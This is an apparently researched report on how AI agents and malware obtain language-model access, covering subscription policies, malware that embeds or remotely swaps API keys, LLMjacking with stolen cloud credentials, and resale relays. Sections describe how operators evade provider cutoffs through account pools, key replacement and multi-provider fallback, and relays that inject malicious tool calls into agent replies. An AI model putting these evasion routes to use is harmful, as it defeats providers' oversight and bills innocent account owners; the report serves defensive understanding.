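Some Google customers reported harsher treatment. In a discussion listed beside *So Can we use the Gemini Subscription for Openclaw now?* on Google's developer forum, a subscriber paying $250 a month complained of a ban without warning. Another customer reported losing access to the Gemini API after using OpenClaw. If these customers' reports are accurate, at least one of them no longer had the option of paying by the token.

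Anthropic soon reconsidered, and in May it announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents and other automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. When the credit ran out, the agents would stop unless the subscriber had turned on extra usage. At current Fable 5.2 prices, $20 would run the household agent for about five days. The $200 credit would run it for the whole month, but would run the coding agent for less than two days.

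Anthropic was due to introduce the new credit on 15 June but paused it that day. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) told customers that use through outside apps still counted towards their ordinary subscription limits. In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some of its more expensive plans. Customers can spend these credits on agents that use an API key.

The rules are still hard to reconcile. A programmer's blog post from July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), reproduces a warning in Pi, an outside coding harness, that Anthropic would bill use of Pi by the token rather than under the subscription. Anthropic also forbids outside developers to route requests through their users' subscriptions, and reserves the right to enforce this without notice. Anthropic probably allows some use of subscriptions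 through outside tools for now and could end it at any time. Anyone running many agents on subscriptions would have to plan for that possibility.

### Malware that carries its own key

Malware that calls a commercial model has to get past the same controls, and it often contains the API key that a provider needs to cut it off. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, used this in the 2025 hunt described earlier. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro wrote rules to search for the patterns that providers build into their keys. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain an identifier in a standard encoding. The rules found the more than 7,000 files, most of them harmless.

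The researchers also searched programs' code for prompts to language models, and used a language model to pick out those that looked malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware with a language model built into how it works. The Windows program uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write, on demand, either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a machine.

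There is no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal in an attack. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it might have been a demonstration or a tool for testing defences. MalTerminal relies on an OpenAI interface that the company has since marked for retirement, which helped researchers date the program (Security Affairs). Such a program can stop working when a provider withdraws an old interface or model, even if its API key is still valid.

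A key written into a program is the same in every copy, so when the provider cancels it, each copy fails at its next request, including copies on machines that no defender has found. The program's author can buy or steal another key, but then has to get a new version of the program onto every machine. The copies also share one account's limits. If 10,000 copies used a single key from a Start account at Anthropic, they would each have five cents to spend per month.

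Google's threat reports describe several programs that reach a model in different ways:

| Program | How it reaches a model | Effect of cancelling one key |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A Gemini key in its code | Cuts off every copy with that key |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Hugging Face tokens, probably stolen | Cuts off copies with that token, and its owner |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's machine | Affects one victim's machine or account |
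| PROMPTLOCK | An open-weight model | None |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini keys that the operator can replace remotely | Interrupts it until a new key arrives |

In June 2025, Google found PROMPTFLUX, a small program that requests new code from Gemini to help it evade antivirus software and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. One version requests a complete rewrite of its own code every hour and instructs the model to keep the API key, so every generation would depend on the same key. Its developer specified the latest version of a Gemini model instead of a fixed one, so that the program wouldn't fail when a version was retired. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished and couldn't yet compromise a victim's machine, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it (Google Threat Intelligence Group).

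PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw calling a language model in a real operation. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. It calls one of Alibaba's Qwen models through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, and the model writes commands for collecting documents and information about the infected computer. APT28 therefore still depended on a provider, even though the model was open-weight.

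QUIETVAULT, which Google has also seen in real operations, steals credentials from software developers and uses any AI tools it finds on their machines to look for more. It needs no key of its own, because the victim has already set up the tools and may be paying for them. Stopping it through the model provider would mean acting on each victim's account separately.

Attackers continued to experiment with commercial models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Honestcue, malware that Google identified in September 2025. It gets code from Gemini and runs it in the computer's memory, which makes the malware harder to find.

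By May 2026 Google was describing malware that worked much more like an agent. PROMPTSPY runs on Android phones and sends a description of the screen to a small Gemini model. The model returns the next tap or swipe, PROMPTSPY carries it out, and the cycle repeats. PROMPTSPY starts with built-in keys, but the operator can send new ones to infected phones without reinstalling anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that the developers expected defenders to block parts of the system. Google also disabled the resources behind this malware and found no apps containing it in Google's app store. But if the operator had other keys and could still reach the phones, cancelling one key would only have interrupted the malware.

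### Limits of cutting off access

A provider can cut off an agent only after noticing it. The household agent makes about 200 requests a day, which wouldn't stand out among a provider's ordinary customers. The content of an agent's requests may look ordinary too. PROMPTSPY, for example, gives the model a harmless role and prompts it to locate buttons on a screen.

SentinelLABS found the keys by examining program files, which works only if someone obtains a copy. If an operator keeps the harness and its keys on a private server, defenders may never get a file to search. The provider then has to rely on its own traffic and account records.

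Operators can also use many accounts at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed one group linked to China using software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a shared pool. Closing one account in a pool removes only a small part of its capacity. Another group tried a script that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google recommends that providers look for the network addresses and other infrastructure that pooling services use, which could let them find many accounts at once.

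Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief's agents, but it also stops every legitimate program that uses the key. If the owner is a company, those programs might include a service its customers depend on. The provider therefore has a reason to contact the owner before cancelling the key, and the thief's agents can keep running in the meantime.

Owners can reduce this problem by giving each program its own key. Anthropic also lets customers divide an account into workspaces with separate limits on spending and speed. A company that did both could cancel a stolen key without stopping its other programs, and the thief could spend no more than the limit on that key's workspace.

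Several providers would have to act to stop an agent that has keys for more than one of them. If a key fails, OpenClaw can try the owner's other accounts with the same provider and then switch to another model, possibly from a different company. It does this automatically if the owner has set up a list of alternatives. A user who has chosen a specific model gets an error message instead. These features are meant to keep ordinary users' agents working during outages, but they would work equally well after a ban.

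Suppose an agent has keys for three providers, and each key has an even chance of being cancelled within a week, independently of the others. The chance of losing all three is one in eight. If 1,000 agents share the same three keys, the whole population has a one-in-eight chance of stopping. If each agent has its own three keys, about 125 agents stop and 875 continue. Providers could raise the chance that an agent loses all three keys by sharing what they find, since one investigation might then get all three cancelled.

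## How stolen credentials turn into model access

A stolen API key lets a thief use an account that already has a working payment method. The account may also have a long history of ordinary use, so the thief can start with much higher limits than a new customer would get. Cloud credentials can be worth more than an API key, because a thief may be able to use them to turn on models that the account's owner has never used.

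### The case that gave LLMjacking its name

In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack that began on a web server running an old version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. That version had a flaw that had been public since 2021. Websites often hold cloud credentials to store files or send email. The attackers broke in, copied the credentials and used them to enter the owner's cloud account, where they tried to run Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock.

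Sysdig then found the tools behind these requests, including a script that could check credentials for ten AI services. Four of the services belonged to model developers (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI) and three to large cloud companies (Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI). The other three were ElevenLabs, MakerSuite and OpenRouter. The attackers used these checks only to learn what each credential could reach and how much use the account allowed, without giving the models any real work. With such a script, a thief with a mixed set of keys can quickly pick out the valuable ones.

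The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program for running a relay service. Such a service passes customers' requests to model providers through a pool of accounts and hides the keys. Some requests made with the stolen credentials carried a label that matched this program. Sysdig took this as a sign that the attackers meant to sell access. The evidence was indirect. Sysdig found a relay of this type running on the internet but could not connect it to the attack. Sysdig also suggested that the attackers may have wanted to extract the models' training data.

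Sysdig called the practice LLMjacking, after cryptojacking (mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers) and proxyjacking (selling the use of their internet connections). Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) defines it as gaining illegal access to a language model, most often with stolen credentials. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), also for Sysdig, explicitly includes the use of exposed model servers. Under either definition, the thief uses the model without obtaining a copy of it. The owner's programs may keep working normally while the bill grows.

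The practice is a little older than the name. In *When AI Gets Hijacked*, the security company Permiso dates its first case to 20 February 2024, when someone used a client's exposed key to run models on Bedrock.

### How Sysdig reached $46,080 a day

Sysdig also estimated the most that an attack like the one in May could cost the account's owner:

daily cost = tokens per minute × price per token × minutes in a day × regions

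500,000 × ($0.016 ÷ 1,000) × 1,440 × 4 = $46,080

Sysdig assumed that the thief could use 500,000 tokens a minute, Amazon's initial quota for Claude 2, in each of four regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, and Sysdig used the average of the two prices. The result is $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, in each region.

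This was the maximum possible loss at 2024 prices and quotas, and Sysdig did not observe a loss of that size. A thief would have had to use the full quota in all four regions for 24 hours without being stopped. The average price is also based on equal amounts of input and output, but output makes up less than 1% of the tokens used by the coding agent described earlier. If every token had been input, the maximum would have been $23,040.

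In September 2024 Sysdig raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. This was again a possible cost, not an actual bill. A thief who used the whole quota would also cause the owner's own requests to fail.

### What the first users wanted

Sysdig kept monitoring attackers' use of Bedrock. The attackers made a few hundred requests a day until July 2024, when the number rose tenfold. Sysdig detected more than 85,000 requests in total, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July and 15,000 on 24 July.

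Those two bursts make up nearly nine tenths of the total, so the tenfold rise is weak evidence of the underlying trend. It also covers only activity that a single company could monitor. The number of internet addresses taking part, which Sysdig also measured, doubled over the first half of 2024. That is somewhat better evidence that more people were involved, although one person can use many addresses.

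About 95% of the prompts were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character. Most of the conversations were sexual. Role-play uses a lot of tokens because the conversations are long, and users of SillyTavern, a popular role-play program, have to provide their own access to a model. Sysdig found that a market had grown up to supply them, using paid accounts, free trials and stolen credentials. English accounted for 80% of the prompts and Korean for 10%. Sysdig could read prompts only in accounts that recorded them, so other thieves may have had different interests.

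Permiso came to a similar conclusion after its researchers deliberately put a working Amazon key in a public file on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 25 June 2024. Strangers were trying it on Bedrock within minutes, and attempts came from 12 networks over the next six weeks. Most were small, but in early August one operator's use jumped, and Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful calls in two days. Nearly all were sexual role-play, and some involved child sexual abuse.

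The whole experiment cost $3,500 (Krebs on Security, 2024), or less than 5 cents per call. That is about 4% of the $92,160 ceiling that Sysdig's formula gives for two days. Permiso's Ian Ahl believed the operator was running a chat service with paying subscribers and using other people's accounts to avoid paying for the model.

Amazon noticed the leaked key on the first day and warned Permiso, but it didn't block the key from using Bedrock until 42 days after the first malicious use. Amazon had restricted the key on 1 August, but its standard restrictions didn't yet cover Bedrock. Amazon objected that the researchers had deliberately published the key and then ignored its warnings. This is a fair objection to the 42-day figure, because an ordinary owner who read the first warning could have cancelled the key at once. But an owner who missed the warning would have had little protection. Around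 the time of Permiso's report, Amazon added Bedrock to the services it restricts when it finds an exposed key.

Other users wanted a model that they couldn't legally buy. Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Among the prompts, Sysdig found a Russian student's university project, a chatbot to give students their timetables and grades. The project included enough names to identify the university. Sysdig believes that the student reached Claude through a bot hosted outside Russia. If so, the student may never have handled the stolen credentials.

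There were also early signs of automation. One attacker had a model write a program that sent requests to Claude 3 Opus continuously, up to five at a time, and saved the replies. Attackers began using Amazon's Converse interface within 30 days of its release. Converse lets a model call outside tools, which an agent needs, but most of Sysdig's examples show people chatting.

### Switching on new models

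In the May 2024 case, the attackers looked for models that the account could already use. Cloud companies didn't enable every model by default. A customer had to request access, which the company might approve automatically or after the customer filled in a short form. Sysdig warned at the time that this step slowed attackers down slightly but was not a security measure.

By September, Sysdig was seeing attackers request access to new models themselves. Permiso saw this too. The attackers reused Amazon's form if the victim had already filled it in, and otherwise submitted one with their own details.

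This greatly increased the number of useful victims. A thief no longer needed to find a company that used language models, because almost any cloud account could provide them if the stolen credentials had enough permissions. A company that had never used a model was also less likely to be watching for model charges. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several incidents Google studied in 2026, the victim had never activated the services the thieves used.

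Thieves also target new models soon after release. Morin reports that they added DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, within days. A thief who uses it through someone else's account avoids paying for the processors to run it.

### Google's cases in 2026

After 2024 the thefts spread across more accounts and the bills grew. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes an attacker who tried to use models in several organisations' Amazon accounts in November 2024. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, covers incidents that its security business Mandiant handled that year. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and worked in finance, retail, technology and transport.

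Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before the thieves lost access, according to a Google statement reported in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). Companies call Mandiant, Google's incident response business, when they have a serious problem, so these bills are probably much larger than usual.

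The thieves most often got in with stolen cloud credentials or login tokens, as The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) explains. Some also found model API keys in public code on GitHub. A group that Google calls UNC6993 used a misconfigured key for a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. The group also tricked people into pasting data that contained their login tokens into a fake page that invited them to join a community of AI users. With a valid token, the thieves didn't need a password or a second login step.

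Inside the victims' accounts, UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and enable more services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go access to premium models, repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts to evade rate limits, and watched the billing page to see how much the victim owed (TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*).

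In the largest case with a known number of calls, a thief supplying Jet Night, a shop that resells model access, made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) presents these calls and the victim's nearly $1 million in charges as one incident, while Sugue reports them separately. If Markovic is right, each call cost about $2, roughly 40 times as much as in Permiso's experiment.

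Two dollars is a lot for one request, enough to buy 250,000 tokens of fresh input or 50,000 tokens of output at Fable 5.2's prices. The last and longest request in the hundred-step coding session described earlier would cost about $1.29 without caching. Customers running agents with long conversations and little caching could therefore account for much of the bill, although a more expensive model would also raise the cost per request.

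The nearly $1 million is also about 20 times Sysdig's 2024 ceiling for a whole day. Higher prices explain little of the difference. Input tokens cost $8 per million for Claude 2 and cost the same for Fable 5.2 today, while the price of output tokens has risen only from $24 to $40 per million. More likely, the victim's account allowed far more use than the starting quota Sysdig assumed.

At an even pace, the charges would have passed $100,000 in about 50 minutes. Most companies check their cloud bills much less often than that. Google's cases don't support TechRadar's faster figure of "six digits in six minutes". A spending cap would have limited the damage. A new account on Anthropic's Start tier, which has a $500 monthly cap, could have paid for only about 250 calls at this price. Google's recommendations include spending caps, a separate quota for each model, and restrictions on which models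 a key can use.

### Thefts from companies that hold other people's keys

A thief can collect many keys at once by breaking into a company that stores them for its customers. AI developer platforms often hold their customers' API keys because they run developers' programs or give them tools for building with AI. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine of these platforms disclosed security incidents in October 2026. By 3 November, three more had reported incidents. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

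Public accounts of these attacks show intruders searching for stored settings that gave access to AI services. Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of a swarm of agents, so at least some of the thieves may have used AI agents to steal the inference that agents need. It isn't certain that the same people were behind all of the attacks, and the platforms were still investigating many of them.

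Read and McCarthy, of the security company Wiz, followed a company's key stolen in one of these breaches. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone spent about a minute testing keys from several organisations. They first sent a request to Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then one to Opus 5.5, which succeeded. For the next few days the key was used for only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently by a program checking that it was still valid.

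Heavy use began four days after the first test. Over 30 hours the thief made about 800,000 calls to Bedrock, and around 90% of them succeeded. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models. Amazon's service spread the traffic across many regions, so rate limits affected only about 6% of the calls. The calls stopped when the key no longer worked.

The owner therefore had four days to prevent nearly all of the abuse by cancelling the key, but the thief's use during that time was too small to stand out on a bill. Stopping the abuse in time would have required the developer platform to discover the breach and warn its customers quickly, or Amazon to recognise the tests.

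The cases with published call counts compare as follows:

| Who reported it | When | Calls | Duration | Calls per hour | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | July 2024 | 61,000 | 3 hours | about 20,000 | Not published |
| Permiso | August 2024 | over 75,000 | 2 days | about 1,600 | $3,500 for the whole experiment |
| Google | 2026 | over 500,000 | under 8 hours | over 62,500 | nearly $1 million |
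| Read and McCarthy | October 2026 | about 800,000 | 30 hours | about 27,000 | Not published |

The number of calls is a poor guide to cost. Permiso's thief made more calls in total than Sysdig's thief did in the July burst, but cost the researchers only $3,500. Smaller victims can lose much less than the companies in Google's report. After the OpenCode breach, individual customers reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars.

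### Why thieves want model access

Permiso found that for years, thieves with a stolen Amazon cloud key almost always tried to send spam or start servers to mine cryptocurrency. By late 2024, Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, was among the first services they tried.

Stolen credentials are attractive partly because providers charge for models by use, so the thief needn't buy anything in advance and the account's owner may not see the charges until later. The thief also has no reason to economise. An operator who pays for an agent will try to cache its input, shorten its conversations and choose a cheap model where possible, but a thief can send everything to the best model available.

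A thief can also scale up model use immediately. A cryptocurrency miner has to start servers and keep them running, and each one adds only a small amount to the bill. If an H100 rents for $4 an hour, a thief would need about 31,000 of them to run up $1 million in eight hours. With a model API, the provider already has the processors running, so the thief only has to send more requests. Google also contrasts the slow drain of cryptojacking with large model charges within hours.

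A single stolen key gives a thief as much capacity as the account's limits allow, whereas the operators of the Mirai botnet had to infect one device after another.

The third attraction is resale. Many people want access to the best models, including role-players, users in sanctioned countries and criminals who don't want an account in their own name. A relay service can sell to all of them without giving anyone the key. Buyers don't need to know how to break into a cloud account, and the seller can charge far less than the provider because the victim pays for the tokens. The $1 million bill was the list price of what the thief's customers used, so the thief probably earned much less.

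Demand for stolen access may also come from companies that train models. OpenCode and CommandCode, two of the platforms attacked in October 2026, attributed their breaches to attempts at distillation, training one model on the output of another. Distillation requires a very large number of replies from a strong model. Read and McCarthy consider it a source of demand alongside the resale market.

Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking. Google, Sysdig, Permiso and Wiz all sell security products, so they have some interest in presenting the threat as serious. But they found similar behaviour in different accounts, and Permiso's experiment showed that strangers will quickly use an exposed key.

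Some thieves already use stolen access to run agents. TechRadar describes one attacker who enabled agents in a victim's cloud account and set up relays under the name D1337-KAIROS. The attacker also installed a hidden program that sent instructions to a language model and ran the resulting commands on the machine hosting the program. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue that companies should secure their models partly to prevent "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" on everyone else.

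## How stolen model access is resold and at what price

People who use stolen model access often didn't steal it themselves. Some criminals collect keys and logins, and others test them. Relay services pool the ones that work, and shops sell access to the pool. Qian reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that almost nobody in the Chinese trade does all of these jobs. If a provider shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, so a replacement can start quickly.

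### Collecting and testing

Besides breaking into cloud accounts and developer platforms, collectors use infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. Infostealers bring in so much data that sellers give some away to attract subscribers. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login security company Okta, examines one free batch that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Okta found that the batch came from 5,871 infected machines and contained 561 login tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of them unexpired. It also contained 24 working API keys for AI services, about one for every 245 machines.

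Finding those 24 keys means searching through seven gigabytes of other data. Okta saw software that searches stolen data specifically for AI accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who include "checkers" with the stolen tokens they sell, so that buyers can see which ones still work. Checking matters because keys stop working over time. When Fishbein tested keys from old program files, almost none still worked.

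Some shops sell the login itself. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes Telegram sellers who offer round-the-clock support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. But buyers can pass a login on to others, and it stops working when its owner notices the theft. A relay service avoids both problems for the seller.

### What a relay service does

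To use a relay, the customer sets the harness to send its requests to the relay's address, with a key the relay has issued. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) reports that for each request, the relay checks the customer's key, picks an account from its pool, attaches that account's real key and forwards the request to the provider. The relay then returns the reply to the customer and records the tokens used.

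The software for this is free. Willison (2026) describes the two main programs, one-api and its offshoot new-api, as legitimate products for spreading requests across several keys. They also suit resellers well, because they handle customer billing and can retry failed requests. If a victim cancels one key, the relay can switch to the next, and the customer may not notice.

The customer can't see whose account paid for a reply or which model produced it. The provider sees the account and the relay's internet address, but not the customer's address, so closing the account may not stop the agent. The account's owner, who knows nothing about the agent, is billed for its use and may be banned.

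### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up decoy servers (honeypots) that imitate badly secured ones. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) connects some of this activity to a shop that sold access to more than 30 model providers.

Automated scanners first looked for exposed model servers. Machines tied to the shop began testing a server, on average, two to eight hours after it appeared in public scans. They tried the placeholder keys that developers leave in test systems, listed the available models and judged the quality of the replies. The shop advertised on Discord and Telegram, took cryptocurrency and PayPal, and charged 40–60% less than the official price. Cohen and Fogel traced it to someone using the name Hecker, partly through an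 administration page that read "Hiii I'm Hecker".

The 35,000 sessions don't measure the shop's size. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a different campaign looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between the two. Each session is also only an attempt on a decoy, so the count doesn't show how many real servers the shop used or how much access it sold.

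It is also unclear how the shop got access to the models it listed. A typical exposed server runs an open-weight model, so it couldn't supply Claude or GPT. Fishbein's separate scan found that some exposed servers are gateways holding their owners' paid keys, and these could supply commercial models. The shop may also have had other sources. Morin, writing a month later, took the case as proof that LLMjacking had become a commercial business, and there is good evidence for that narrower claim.

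### Transfer stations

The Chinese-language trade is much larger. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell to customers in mainland China, so many developers there buy access to their models from relays known as transfer stations (中转站). These advertise openly on Taobao, a shopping site, and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Customers include students, professors, companies and hobbyists. Qian, drawing partly on informal conversations with people in this market, found that a dollar's worth of tokens usually sells for one yuan, or roughly 14 cents.

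Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has investigated thefts that supplied these relays. In some cases attackers found exposed credentials and added them to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. Unit 42 traced many of the malicious requests to sites running new-api. It puts the traffic at up to tens of millions of calls a day, costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, or around a cent per call. That is far below the $2 per call in the largest case Google reported, and would fit short chats better than long agent sessions.

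Unit 42 also argues that many operators turn to stolen credentials because nobody can profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount. This is true, but operators have other ways to get tokens below full price. Qian lists several:

- opening many accounts to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit
- buying other people's unused allowance
- using company or university discounts
- dividing a $200 monthly subscription among several customers

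The subscription method alone could explain a very low price. If a $200 plan yields $2,000 worth of tokens at API prices, the operator breaks even at 10% of the official rate. Qian adds that some accounts come from stolen credit cards but could not establish how many.

### Stolen access and access that is only cheap

Investigators have the strongest evidence of theft when they trace requests from a victim's account to a seller. A low price alone is much weaker evidence. Unit 42 traced requests this way, and so did Google in the case of Jet Night, the shop behind more than 500,000 calls on one victim's account.

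According to Okta's investigation, *Free tokens for sale*, Poison Claude's operators say they pool Amazon accounts that come with free credit and charge 5–15% of the official price per token. In July 2026, Amazon was offering new customers $100 in credit, with another $100 for completing certain tasks. Okta thinks the operators probably got the accounts through fraudulent sign-ups, which would cheat Amazon but wouldn't add charges to existing customers' bills. Gizmodo calls Poison Claude a marketplace for stolen logins, which doesn't match Okta's description.

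Resellers must constantly renew this supply, because a $100 credit would run the round-the-clock coding agent described earlier for less than a day at Fable 5.2's official price. Poison Claude had 872 active users, according to a figure its operators exposed by mistake. If each user ran one household agent on Fable 5.2, together they would use about 35 such credits a day.

Ecomagent, a similar service with fewer than 1,000 users, claims to use credits meant for startups. Google offers AI startups as much as $350,000 in credits, which could pay for about 90 of the coding agents for a month. An example in Ecomagent's documentation contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but Okta didn't find one when it tested the service. Ecomagent may have changed suppliers, or its claim may be out of date.

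CloseRouter is even harder to classify. According to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026), it advertised a GLM model at $0.053 per million input tokens, less than 5% of the official API's price of $1.12. But GLM is an open-weight model, so CloseRouter could be running it on its own processors, on rented ones or on somebody else's exposed server. CloseRouter also advertised a range of models at around ten cents per million tokens. Whether that is a discount depends on the model, since OpenAI itself charges ten cents per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna.

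The table applies each seller's discount to the coding agent's cost, which is $126 a day on Fable 5.2 when its operator pays Anthropic directly. The resulting prices are only for comparing the discounts, since these sellers may not offer Fable 5.2.

| Seller | Share of official price | Coding agent, cost per day | Source of the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bizarre Bazaar shop | 40–60% | $50–$75 | Exposed servers, perhaps others |
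| Transfer stations | 10–30% | $13–$38 | Mixed; stolen share unknown |
| Poison Claude | 5–15% | $6–$19 | Free credit, according to its operators |
| CloseRouter (GLM only) | about 5% | $6 | Unknown |

The shop most clearly tied to unauthorised access was also the most expensive. With so few sellers, this could easily be chance, but it suggests a buyer can't identify stolen access by its price.

Even at the largest discount, 5% of the official price, running the coding agent on Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as running it on Luna at the full price of $3.06 a day. An operator whose agents can manage with a small model therefore has little reason to buy stolen access, except to get around a ban or stay hidden. The discount matters most for work that needs the strongest models.

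Some shops charge by the request instead of the token. Poison Claude's "unlimited" plans limit the number of prompts but not their length. This suits an agent in a long session, because each later request carries the whole conversation but still counts as one prompt. A seller who is losing money on such customers has a good reason to give them a cheaper model.

### An agent sold without a model

In October 2026 Pogorelec reported that Bitsight, a security company, had found a seller offering MONST3R-AI, a program that uses an AI agent to search for weaknesses in other people's computers. Bitsight had followed 16 criminal forums from February to August. The buyer pastes stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys into a control panel, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. The agent then scans the targets, and the owners of the keys pay for it.

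The seller provides the harness but no model, so the seller doesn't pay for inference. The buyer has to find keys and replace them when they stop working. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for use in such tools. The budget setting is useful even when somebody else is paying, because a stolen key is likely to last longer if its charges build up slowly.

The seller's dashboard listed 1,072 findings by the tool on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify these numbers. It is also unclear what counts as a finding. Scanners often report weaknesses that are harmless or don't exist, and finding a real weakness doesn't mean that anyone broke in. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate.

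A stolen key gives the user access to someone else's account, so any ban falls on the account's owner. Pogorelec also writes that the arrangement gets around the provider's safety training, but a stolen key wouldn't do this by itself, because the requests still go to the provider's model, which may refuse them.

One advertisement doesn't show that many criminals run agents this way. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) finds that attackers mostly use AI to speed up routine work, such as writing phishing messages and translating, and that, contrary to expectations, they have not taken up fully autonomous hacking systems. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum sellers of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok API keys who quickly attracted interest, and forum members who asked each other for help with basic setup. Selling an agent with a simple control panel is one way to reach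 buyers who need that help.

### What the buyer gets for the money

A discounted token may come from a weaker model than the one the customer chose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers and tested three in detail. They sent set questions to 24 model offerings, compared the answers with those of known models, and found that 11 didn't match the advertised model. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

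Gemini 2.5 Flash passed this identity test at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had limited how much the model could reason before answering, which would save money. An agent using such a service might fail at tasks that the real model could finish, or need many more steps to finish them.

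Paying more doesn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found that answers differed from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The sample also left out relays that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English site, which make up much of the trade described here.

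A relay that swaps in a cheaper model for only some answers could escape such tests. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from Luna, which costs a hundredth as much, and their method flagged only 4% of the mixtures. A relay's behaviour can also change quickly. When the researchers repeated their tests of relays 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed from suspicious to normal or vice versa.

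The number of tokens on the bill may be wrong as well. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The relays might have been adding hidden instructions or overcounting. At one of them, Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens. An agent would pay this surcharge at every step. Over the hundred-step coding session, it would add between 420,000 and 6 million tokens to the 8.4 million the session needs.

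Losing the cache can raise an agent's bill even more. Providers cache text separately for each account, so when a relay switches accounts, the provider has to process the whole conversation again. Without any caching, the coding agent would cost about $1,670 a day on Fable 5.2 at official prices. A relay charging 10% of that would bill $167, more than the $126 Anthropic would charge with caching. To be cheaper for this agent, a relay without caching would have to charge less than about 7.5% of the official price. Some relays presumably keep each conversation on one account to avoid this. Many buyers couldn't open an official account, so they may pay the higher total.

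A relay's operator can also read each prompt and reply, along with any files or passwords the agent has sent to the model, because the connection is encrypted on either side of the relay but not inside it. Qian heard from Chinese developers that some operators make most of their profit by selling these records, which are useful for training other models. Nobody has verified this, although collections of Claude's outputs with no clear origin do circulate online. Criminal customers take a similar risk with any shop they use. Earlier in 2026, intruders broke into WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and exposed the email addresses and payment data of about 19,000 users.

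Relays pose a further danger to agents because an agent's harness carries out the instructions it receives in replies. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 relays in which nine inserted malicious tool calls into replies and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies, but four of their relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. Most relays therefore seem not to tamper with replies, at least under test. But someone who ran a thousand agents through one dishonest relay would let its owner run commands on every agent's host.

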